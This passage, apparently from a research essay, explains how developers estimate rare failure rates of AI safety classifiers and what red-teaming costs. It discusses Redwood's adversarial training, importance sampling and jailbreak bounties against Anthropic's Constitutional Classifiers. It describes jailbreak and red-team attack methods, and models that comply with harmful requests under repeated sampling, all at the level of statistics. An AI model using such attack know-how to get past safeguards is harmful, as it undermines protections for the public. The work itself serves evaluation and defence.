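After several rounds of finding failures and retraining, developers need to know how often the system still fails in ordinary use. They can't work this out from the failures they have collected. Suppose contractors spend two weeks attacking the story company's filter and produce 1,000 confirmed failures. The contractors could have written the same 1,000 texts whether the filter misses one ordinary injury in a hundred or one in ten million.

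The share of adversarial texts that a classifier misses depends on how the project collected the texts, so it doesn't give a failure rate. Redwood's rewriting page let contractors submit a text only once the target classifier accepted it. As Ziegler and colleagues point out, each classifier therefore missed 100% of the adversarial texts aimed at it, regardless of how good it was.

### When a deliberately chosen sample gives a failure rate

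Developers can still estimate a failure rate from a search if they know how likely the search was to produce each input. Let P(x) be the probability of input *x* in ordinary use and Q(x) the probability that the search produces it. Let c(x) be 1 if the input is a failure and 0 if not. The failure rate is

Σ P(x) c(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × c(x).

The right-hand side is an average over inputs from the search, in which each failure has the weight P(x)/Q(x). With *n* inputs from the search, the estimate is therefore

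(1/n) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × c(xᵢ).

This is called *importance sampling*. If the search produces some text 1,000 times as often as ordinary use does, a failure on that text counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the search has some chance of producing every failure that can occur in ordinary use.

Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that any red-teaming method can supply such an estimate as long as someone can compute these ratios. We can't compute them for human writers, because we have no way to work out the probability that a contractor would write one particular sentence about wine-coloured wetness. P(x) is also practically zero for many handwritten texts, because the generator would almost never write them.

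The ratios are easy to compute when software chooses the inputs from a known pool. Suppose the story company has a pool of 1,000,000 stories that its filter accepted, and a second detector flags 10,000 of them as suspicious. The company has people label 2,000 of the flagged stories and 2,000 of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Injuries, unknown to the company | 50 | 10 |
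| Stories labelled | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Injuries found, on average | 10 | 0.02 |
| Number of injuries that each find represents | 5 | 495 |
| Upper limit on injuries, with 95% confidence | about 85 | about 1,485 |

By labeling flagged stories, the company finds about ten injuries it can train on, and multiplying by five gives the right total of 50. The other 2,000 labels will almost certainly all be clean, but by the rule of three, the injury rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,000, or 1,485 injuries among the 990,000 unflagged stories. To lower that limit to 50 injuries, the company would need about 59,400 clean labels.

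If the company had instead labelled 4,000 stories at random from the whole pool, it would probably have found no injuries. But 4,000 clean labels would have put an upper limit of about 750 on the total. Labelling suspicious stories is much better than random sampling for finding failures, but worse for ruling out failures that the detector doesn't flag.

### Redwood's failure rate in ordinary use

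Redwood measured its system's failure rate on random text, which avoids the problem of unknown probabilities. The measurement required a different correction because each of the 100,033 test snippets had only one completion from the generator, whereas in use the generator keeps trying until a completion is accepted or it gives up.

The classifier might accept only one in 20 completions of a prompt from the middle of a sword fight. In use, the system will almost always produce a sentence for this prompt eventually. The test set has only one completion for the prompt, with a 95% chance of rejection, so such prompts appear among the accepted snippets 20 times too rarely. If the classifier also makes more mistakes on fights, the share of injuries among the accepted test snippets will be lower than in use.

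Let a(x) be the chance that the classifier accepts a completion of prompt *x*, and m(x) the chance that a completion is injurious and the classifier accepts it. The system only outputs accepted completions, so its output is injurious with probability m(x)/a(x). To average this over prompts, the team gave each accepted snippet a weight of 1/a(x):

failure rate = (total weight of accepted snippets that are injurious) / (total weight of all accepted snippets).

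The paper's formula sums over the whole test set, which would include injuries the classifier caught, but the surrounding text describes accepted snippets. To estimate a(x), the team generated 100 more completions for each prompt and counted how many the classifier accepted. The weights ranged from 1 to 100.

The baseline classifier had an estimated 3.0 failures per 100,000 outputs (95% confidence interval 0 to 7.0). The classifier trained on all three attacks had an estimated 2.2 (95% confidence interval 0 to 5.6). Across the story company's 300 million stories, those rates would mean about 9,000 injuries before adversarial training and 6,600 after it.

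Both classifiers missed two injuries, so the drop from 3.0 to 2.2 is not evidence of improvement. The rate fell because the final classifier's two misses had lower weights. The weights of all accepted snippets add up to roughly 100,000, or one per prompt, so the baseline's two misses must have had a combined weight of about 3.0 and the final classifier's about 2.2.

The intervals are also too narrow. The team calculated them with a *bootstrap*, which redraws the prompts at random many times, with repeats, and recalculates the estimate each time. It can only reuse misses already in the test set. One more miss, on a prompt where the classifier accepts one completion in 100, would have had a weight of 100 and raised the estimate from about 3 to about 100 in 100,000. Such a miss could easily be absent, because the test set has a 99% chance of containing only a rejected completion for any such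 prompt. Ziegler and colleagues think they probably missed a few failures with high weights, and that the true rate could be substantially higher. The lower limits of zero can't be right either, since both classifiers let injuries through. Ignoring the weights, two misses among roughly 73,000 accepted snippets are compatible with any rate from about 0.3 to 10 in 100,000.

### How many labels a comparison needs

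A larger test could in principle show whether adversarial training had helped. For two small failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of labelled outputs needed for each classifier is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Failures in 100,000 before | Failures in 100,000 after | Labelled outputs for each classifier |
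|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.2 | about 6.4 million |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | about 1.6 million |
| 3.0 | 0.3 | about 350,000 |

So Redwood's test could easily have missed even a tenfold improvement. Ziegler told Filan that in hindsight it was unsurprising that adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text.

These figures assume a separate random sample for each classifier. Developers can save labels by running both classifiers on the same texts and labelling only those that one accepts and the other rejects, because a text that both accept doesn't change the difference between their miss counts. This comparison shows which classifier misses more, but not how often both miss a failure. Statisticians have several ways to estimate such small probabilities without millions of labels, each with its own assumptions.

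### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Ziegler and colleagues suggested that later projects try *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one very small probability into a series of larger ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). The method needs a score that rises as an input comes closer to causing a failure.

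1. Draw 10,000 inputs from a model of ordinary use and score them.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the first level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Then change each copy at random many times, undoing any change that takes its score below the level.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the level reaches the score that counts as a failure.

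The random changes also follow the model of ordinary use, so the inputs stay representative of those above the level. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived:

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × …

where *s* is the score and L₁, L₂ and so on are the levels. If a tenth survive each of five stages and 30% of the inputs then fail, the failure rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or 3 in a million.

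Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had specified 500 properties of the network, and formal proofs had shown that 172 could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, while random sampling missed the eight rarest, even with ten billion samples per property. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with random sampling.

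A story filter has no suitable score, because the classifier's score shows how close a text is to acceptance, and only a reader can tell how close it is to describing an injury. Webb and colleagues made 1,000 random changes to each of 10,000 inputs at every stage, and no team of readers could do the ten million evaluations this requires. A model could replace the readers, but the estimate would then depend on the model's definition of an injury.

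*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies the same decomposition to language models. It finds that importance sampling over inputs often fails on the rarest outputs, because the search discovers no input that triggers them and the estimate falls to zero. It also proposes a new way to score such estimates. An underestimate may hide a real failure and an overestimate may lead auditors to investigate a harmless one, so a fair score has to penalise both across probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude.

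### Learning where to look from weaker versions

When the only signal is whether a run failed, there are no intermediate scores to guide a search for failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem with a simulated humanoid that learned to stand without falling. After 300,000 training runs, it fell only once in about 110,000 runs, so a model trained on its falls would have had almost no examples to learn from.

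The researchers trained a neural network on falls from earlier in the humanoid's training, when it was less stable, to estimate f(x), the probability of failure from starting position *x*. To find a failure, they drew many starting positions at random and ran the humanoid from the one with the highest f(x). To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling. They drew positions at random, kept each one with probability √f(x), and gave each failure a weight proportional to 1/√f(x). They did the same with a simulated car, where a failure was hitting a wall.

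| Number of runs | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows give medians for five agents. In the last two rows, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of attempts. For the humanoid, the predictor made finding a failure about 3,100 times more efficient, but estimating the rate only 34 times more efficient. The gain was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to include every common kind of failure in the right proportion, while a single good guess is enough to find one failure.

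The method assumes that weaker versions of the system fail in ways related to how the final version fails. If the predictor gives a low score to a kind of failure that only the final version has, the method will rarely sample it and will usually underestimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running ordinary random tests, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

Redwood's classifiers may have met this assumption, because attacks on the last one worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. The humanoid's failure rate was even lower than Redwood's, and 15,000 labels would have been affordable. But stories vary far more than starting positions, so the method might have saved far fewer labels. An estimate within a factor of three would also have been too rough to distinguish 3.0 from 2.2.

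### Estimating an output without finding an input that causes it

Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, compared several ways of estimating the probability of events that occur between once in a billion inputs and once in 100,000. Each event was a small language model rating a particular token (a word or symbol) as the most likely to come next. They used models with one, two or four layers and drew each input token independently from a fixed probability distribution. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about four billion random inputs. Each method could then use only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of the events even once.

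Importance sampling did best. It measured which input tokens made the target output more likely, drew those tokens more often, and used the known probability ratios to correct for the oversampling. Another approach, *activation extrapolation*, recorded the model's internal activity on random inputs and estimated how often that activity would reach the region that produces the target output, without searching for inputs that caused it. One version split each sample's activity into two parts and assumed that the parts were independent. This allowed every first part to be paired with every second part, which turned 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones.

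Activation extrapolation was less accurate, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because it might work where no search can find a failure. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a particular hash, but the hash behaves like a random number, so the probability of getting that hash is easy to calculate. Developers could also train a model to lower such an estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, but activation extrapolation would let them train against a failure without an example of it.

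These experiments differ greatly from the story filter in that their inputs were not natural text and a program could recognise the event. Wu and Hilton suggest that a formal event could include another model's answer to a question, such as whether some code has bugs, but that would still leave out human judgement.

### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

A language model's outputs are better suited to importance sampling than human writing, because the model assigns a probability to every token it produces. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular request. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity, which they calculated from the average difference between safe and unsafe examples. They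 drew replies from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by

(probability of the reply under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version).

With 1,000 replies per request, this method gave about the same estimates as 10,000 replies from the original model. For some requests, 500 replies were enough to estimate a harmful-reply probability of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary replies would usually contain no harmful ones.

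Testing each request once can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes comply with. Researchers put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely reply, but when it gave 10,000 replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

An automated judge decided which replies were harmful, and at this scale even a very low false-alarm rate matters. If a model never complied, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would still flag at least one reply for about 63% of requests. On Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged at least one reply for only 17.9% of requests, so if false alarms were equally likely on every request, at most about 2 in 100,000 of that model's replies can have been false alarms. The judge may be less reliable on other models, so people should check a sample of the flagged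 replies, starting with those with the largest weights.

The story company could use the same method by making a version of its generator that writes about injuries more often, running the filter on the results, and having people label the stories that get through. The company would know the ratios for each prompt. But the altered generator might mostly add stabbings, while the filter's remaining misses are remarks about past lives and old friends. The estimate would be correct on average, but most samples would contain none of those remarks, so the estimates from them would be too low.

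### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

All these methods estimate risk for inputs like the ones that developers can sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predicted how bad the worst input would be in a much larger set. For each of 1,000 requests, say, they measured *p*, the probability that the model would respond with the unwanted behaviour. They converted each probability to a score,

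ψ = −log(−log p),

and took the ten highest. By a result from extreme value theory, the tail of many distributions approaches a shape in which

log(share of requests that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fitted this line to the ten points and extended it. They predicted the worst of 100,000 requests by reading off the score where the share is 1 in 100,000.

In one set of tests, a model wrote requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

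The researchers could also combine the probabilities into the chance of at least one failure in *n* requests:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one harmful reply can be high even when no single request is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply, at least one such reply is almost certain.

The forecasts use ten points, so an unusual sample can skew them. They also assume that requests in use come from the same source as those in the test, but attackers change their requests after seeing what fails. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets up to 1,000 times larger than the sample. The story company would be forecasting from tens of thousands of stories to 300 million, which is a larger increase, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

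Most of the tests also used shortcuts to measure *p*, such as the probability of one fixed sentence about making chlorine gas. Angell and colleagues instead used their importance-sampling estimates to predict average and worst-case harm on new requests. They found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a careful measurement for one wording may be a poor guide to the probability for another.

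### What a longer time to break shows

None of these methods covers text that only an attacker would write. For such text, Redwood measured the average time contractors needed per confirmed failure, and found that adversarial training doubled it. If an attacker makes *r* attempts an hour and each succeeds with probability *q*, the average time is 1/(rq) hours. A doubling means that the same people, working the same way, succeed half as often per hour.

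The time contractors need to find a failure is far easier to measure than the failure rate in ordinary use. If failures turn up independently, about 33 confirmed failures against each classifier give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in that time. At 13 minutes per failure for one classifier and 26 for the other, collecting them takes about 21 hours of attacks. Detecting a halving of the failure rate in ordinary use would take 1.6 million labels for each classifier. Contractors differ in skill, so a real test needs more than 33 failures per classifier, but it would still take far less work than labeling ordinary use.

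To make the comparison fair, Redwood gave each classifier roughly the same number of hours, because individual contractors might be better at attacking one classifier than another. Each contractor spent at least three days on each classifier, long enough to learn its weaknesses, and Redwood stopped counting time after five minutes without activity.

The time needed to break the classifier still depends on who attacks it and what they are trying to do. The contractors found mostly borderline failures, while a researcher with other ideas found the exploding eyes. Different instructions, better tools or a stricter definition of injury would have changed the figures even if the classifier had stayed the same. The time to break a system is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the time the same people took to break another system under the same conditions.

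An average can also hide how hard the first discovery was. Suppose an attacker takes ten hours to find a trick, then uses it to produce another 99 failures at five minutes each. The average is 11 minutes per failure. A filter for which an attacker finds a new trick every 11 minutes would have the same average but be much worse. Ziegler and colleagues proposed measuring how hard it is to find a *novel* failure, but their figure counts every confirmed one. Recording the time to each new kind of failure would be closer to what they proposed.

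If attackers are the main danger in use, the average time they need to break the system gives a rough forecast of how often it will fail. At 26 minutes per failure, 10,000 hours of attacks by similar people would produce about 23,000 failures. Raising the average to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, would take roughly 12 more doublings.

### When nobody finds a failure

If failures turn up at random and a red team finds none in 300 hours, it can be 95% confident that the average time to find one is at least 100 hours, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. This estimate applies only to the same people using the same methods. If the attackers all share an idea of what the system is for, they could search for 3,000 hours without trying an input that breaks it.

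Uesato and colleagues searched for failures simply by rerunning each trained agent from every starting position that had made it fail during training. This often found failures sooner than random testing did. But one humanoid agent no longer fell from any of those positions, although it still fell from others. It had learned to handle those positions without becoming safe in general. A project that tests a filter only on its old adversarial examples could likewise overestimate the filter's reliability.

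Jones and colleagues point out that a search can mislead by finding a failure so unusual that it would never occur in use, or by missing a common one because it varied the wrong part of the input or stopped too early. For the story company, an unusual failure may still be worth fixing if readers can submit their own prompts, because a reader may trigger it on purpose.

Webb and colleagues' method proves that a failure exists whenever its estimate is above zero, because it has then found an input that fails. If the estimate drops below a chosen minimum, the method stops and reports zero, so it cannot rule out failures rarer than that minimum. The researchers warn that the method may not be appropriate where there is an effective adversary, who needs only one failing input. Formal verification can prove that a network never violates a property, but it does not scale to the networks that many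 applications use. It also needs a mathematical definition of the property, and nobody has one for whether a story describes an injury.

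## What each label costs

Discussions of what human labels cost often confuse three different prices:

- The *price per label* is what a project pays for one judgement on one text.
- The *price per confirmed failure* is everything it spends to obtain one failure that independent labellers agree is real.
- The *price per measured gain* is what it spends to make the system more reliable by a stated amount, such as halving the failure rate, and to show that it has done so.

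A project can do well on one of these and badly on another. Labeling random text is cheap, but nearly all of that text is harmless. Even when failures are cheap to find, training on thousands of them may not make the system noticeably safer in ordinary use.

### Building up the price of a failure

Suppose a writer earns *w* an hour and spends *t* hours on each candidate. Then *k* people label it at a price of *c* each, and a share *q* of the candidates turn out to be real failures. The price per confirmed failure is

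(wt + kc) / q.

Dividing the cost per candidate by *q*, the fraction of candidates that labellers confirm as failures, gives the cost per confirmed failure, including the money spent on unsuccessful candidates. If a writer paid $30 an hour takes six minutes per candidate, and two labellers charge 30 cents each to check it, a candidate costs $3.60. If labellers confirm half of the candidates, a confirmed failure costs $7.20.

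Random sampling requires no writing, so *t* is zero and *q* is the failure rate. The price is then close to *c*/*q*, because only the few texts the first labeller flags need a second label.

### Redwood's figures

When Redwood first announced its results, it estimated that finding one failure of the baseline classifier by random sampling would take 30,000 labelled snippets and cost about $10,000, or about 33 cents a snippet. A contractor with the rewriting tools needed 13 minutes to find one. Redwood put the cost of that time at about $8, which works out to about $37 an hour. The table applies that hourly rate to the other times Ziegler and colleagues measured.

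| How people found the failure | Effort per failure | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, baseline classifier | 30,000 labels | $10,000 |
| Deliberate attack without tools, baseline | 20 minutes | $12 |
| Deliberate attack with tools, baseline | 13 minutes | $8 |
| Deliberate attack without tools, final classifier | 44 minutes | $27 |
| Deliberate attack with tools, final classifier | 26 minutes | $16 |

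The times in the table already include unsuccessful attempts, so dividing by *q* again would count those attempts twice. Checking the rewrites is an additional cost. Each rewrite got two labels, some got a third, and 84% passed, so each confirmed failure took about two and a half labels. At 33 cents per label, that adds a little over 80 cents per confirmed failure.

The $37 figure is calculated from two rounded numbers and may not be what contractors earned. Ziegler and colleagues say they had no access to hourly pay because they had contracted the labelling to a third party, which presumably kept some of the money.

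### Where the thousandfold saving comes from

Redwood said that finding failures with its tools was about 1,000 times cheaper than finding them by random sampling. A reader objected that contractors without the tools would also find failures far more often than random sampling does, so the comparison was not like-for-like. The team agreed, and its later experiment confirmed the objection. Asking people to look for failures cut the cost of each one from $10,000 to $12, a factor of about 800, and giving them the tools cut it to $8, a further factor of 1.5.

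The $10,000 is also very uncertain, because it depends on only two missed injuries. Those two are compatible with failure rates from about 0.3 to 10 in 100,000, which would put the price of a random failure between $3,300 and $110,000. The tool-assisted attack would then be 400 to 14,000 times cheaper, so "1,000 times" is only a rough estimate.

A larger problem is that the two methods find different kinds of failures. Random sampling, at $10,000 each, finds failures that readers would meet in ordinary text. The contractors' $8 failures were mostly borderline, and training on them did not measurably lower the failure rate on ordinary text. If the aim is to reduce that rate, these cheap failures may be worth very little.

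Egregious failures cost more. The exploding-eyes snippet took about 40 minutes to make, which would cost $25 at the contractors' rate and more at a researcher's. That was also a single successful attempt by someone who knew the classifier well, so the average could be much higher. Ziegler guessed that finding one without tools takes several hours, and four hours would cost about $150 at the contractors' rate.

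### What other projects paid

Beat the Machine paid workers much less for each find, with a bonus of at most 50 cents per confirmed error. Workers also received a basic payment for submitting addresses, but 27% of hate-speech submissions were errors, so this added less than a cent per error. Checking probably cost more than the bonuses, because judges had to read 3.7 pages for every confirmed error. At Redwood's 33 cents a label, that would be about $1.20, for a total of around $1.70. Only 9% of pages spread evenly over the classifier's scores were errors, so labelling those pages would cost $3.70 per error at the same price.

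The low bonus was possible partly because workers weren't paid for time spent on unsuccessful searches. A worker who needed 13 minutes to earn 50 cents would have made $2.30 an hour. Finding existing web pages was probably quicker than writing Redwood's rewrites, but a project can pay far less for a failure than the time spent on it is worth.

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations attacking an AI assistant, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack. They found that workers could complete at least two sets an hour, so pay was at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage. A smaller group, recruited through the freelance site Upwork, earned $20 an hour.

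About 35% of attacks succeeded by the attackers' own ratings, so each apparent success cost between $4.30 and $5.40. But when three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, they and the original attackers often disagreed about which had worked. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.32 on the five-point scale, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. If reviewers had confirmed only half of the apparent successes, each confirmed success would have cost $9 to $11, before paying the reviewers.

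Bounties offer much larger sums for failures that are much harder to find. To test its first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a *universal* jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues report that the company invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a universal jailbreak.

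Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys about hours worked. That is about $20 for each hour spent attacking, or between $13 and $29 given the uncertainty about the hours. Each report cost $840 on average. Only nine reports showed reasonably detailed answers to more than six of the questions, so the cost was over $10,000 for each of those.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak, so the price of finding one remained unknown. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, it was probably at least a third of the total spent, or about $32,000, for those attackers at that rate of pay.

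In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week, with eight questions to get past. Anthropic reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to get past all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four participants got past all eight, one with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal, and the company paid the four a total of $55,000.

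The prizes averaged $15 per hour across all participants' time, but 335 participants received nothing. Paying for all 3,700 hours at Redwood's rate would have cost about $137,000. A contest can therefore be a cheap way to collect a rare failure if enough people will work for a small chance of a prize, though the payout doesn't measure how much effort it took to find the failure.

### How the price rises as systems improve

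Failures cost more to find in a better system, because people take longer to find each one. At Redwood, adversarial training doubled the cost per failure from $8 to $16 when people used the tools. The cost has risen much more for some commercial systems.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares attacks on two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and over seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. At Redwood's rate, the price rose from $6 to about $260, although such experts probably charge more. The tasks also differed, because the experts could use a publicly known weakness in the first system but needed a new attack for the second.

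Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against especially heavily. UK AISI found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find for other kinds of request. Even among very recent systems, some could be jailbroken with basic attacks, while others took specialists many hours. An increase in the time needed to find one kind of failure is therefore little evidence about the time needed to find another.

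Cunningham and colleagues report how many queries attackers sent to four versions of Anthropic's filter. A serious failure here means an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Version of the filter | Queries | Serious failures | Queries per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
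| Two such classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

The trend is encouraging, but the last figure depends on a single failure. If the final system had been as easy to break as the earliest one, attackers would have found about 3.7 serious failures on average in 198,000 queries, but one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the terms of the bounty between the second and third versions.

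The hours reported by successful attackers understate the total effort in such programmes because they leave out everyone who tried and failed. On the earliest version, four attacks worked on all eight questions, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average. The only such attack on the second version took 100 hours. The final system's one serious failure took its finder 30 hours, but all the attackers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. At $37 an hour, that failure cost about $1,100 if the organiser pays only the successful attacker, and about $64,000 if it pays everyone. Redwood's figures include all the contractors' time, so they should be compared with the larger amount.

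Developers want failures to be easy to find while they are collecting training data but hard to find once the system is in use, because real attackers have to search for them too. Tools that only the developers have can help with both, since they make failures easier for the developers to find without making them easier for anyone else to find.

### What generated candidates save

When a model writes the candidates, the writing costs almost nothing and most of the cost is checking them. Labellers judged 21% of Redwood's GPT-3 paraphrases injurious. At one 33-cent label per paraphrase, each injurious one cost about $1.60 to find, a fifth of the price of a tool-assisted rewrite. Labelling every paraphrase twice would have raised the cost to $3.20.

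The comparison makes the paraphrases look better than they are, because each one needed a handwritten original, and a classifier probably learns less from ten versions of one stabbing than from ten unrelated injuries.

The saving disappears if too few candidates are real failures. With one label per candidate, generated text is cheaper than an $8 rewrite only if at least one candidate in 24 is a failure. Against the final classifier, where a rewrite costs $16, one in 48 is enough. At one in 1,000, labelling would cost $330 for every failure found. Whether generation stays worthwhile as a system improves therefore depends on which rises faster, the number of candidates people must read to find a failure or the time they need to write one.

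Models can also save money by helping writers instead of replacing them. In the question-answering experiment by Bartolo and colleagues, the most useful drafts cut the time per confirmed failure from 192 minutes to 29. At Redwood's rate, the cost would fall from about $118 to $18.

### When only an expert can judge

Redwood could pay 33 cents because almost anyone can recognise an injury. Ganguli and colleagues collected attacks requesting instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine, and they were not sure their workers knew enough to judge the replies. They suggest asking outside organisations that specialise in such subjects to do the red-teaming.

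Expert labels change which method is affordable. Suppose a chemist charges $150 an hour and takes ten minutes to check a reply, so that each label costs $25. Labeling 30,000 random replies to find one failure would cost $750,000. If half of the adversarial candidates were real failures, labeling each candidate twice would cost $100 per confirmed failure, several times what Redwood paid for the writing. Raising the share of real failures from 50% to 80% would save $37.50 per confirmed failure, enough to pay for another hour of a contractor's time. When checking is this expensive, paying writers to be more careful can lower the total cost.

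Anthropic avoided most of this expense by having models grade the answers. In the public demonstration, Claude compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and decided whether the two shared enough detail. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome with an improved grader. That rate is probably low enough for awarding prizes, especially since participants could resubmit, but far too high for measuring a failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies.

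### The price of a measured gain

Redwood's adversarial training data cost roughly $37,000, estimated from the figures above at $8 for each of about 3,000 injurious rewrites, $12 for each of 690 handwritten injuries and 33 cents for each of 12,514 paraphrases. The true figure could be lower, because writers collecting training data had to meet a looser threshold than those in the timed tests. The estimate excludes retraining. Redwood trained each classifier 25 times with different settings, using one graphics processor for 12 hours each time, and kept the best.

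Redwood spent roughly $37,000 and doubled the time that contractors needed to break the classifier. This spending did not measurably reduce the failure rate on ordinary text, so the cost of reducing that rate is still unknown.

Showing that a gain is real can cost more than producing it. The 21 hours of attacks needed to detect a doubling in the time to break would cost only some $800. But the 1.6 million labels per classifier needed to detect a halving of the failure rate would cost more than $1 million for the pair. Redwood's own test of ordinary text, which could not separate the classifiers, had at least two labels for each of its 100,033 snippets. If each label cost 33 cents, the test cost about $66,000. (If the 33 cents covered both labels, it cost half that.)

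Further gains may be much more expensive than the first, because every doubling of the time to break also doubles the price of the failures used in the next round of training. At a constant $37,000 each, the 12 or so doublings needed to reach 2,000 hours would cost around $440,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. If each doubling instead took the same number of failures as the first, at rising prices, the twelfth alone would cost about $150 million, and all 12 about $300 million. Better tools, or models that learn more from each failure, would reduce these sums, but it is impossible to tell by how much from Redwood's single doubling.
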